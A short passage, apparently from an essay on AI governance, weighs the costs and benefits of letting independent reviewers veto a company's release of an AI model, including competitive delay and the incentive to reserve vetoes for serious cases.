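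If the reviewers were too cautious, their veto would cost the company a few weeks of sales. If they were right, it would stop the executive from releasing the model before anyone else had heard the objection. The company would probably complain that even a short delay could lose it customers to a competitor, and it might be right, so the rule would work best if it applied to all leading developers. Reviewers who vetoed releases over every minor doubt would soon lose the independent body's sympathy, which gives them some reason to save the veto for serious cases.
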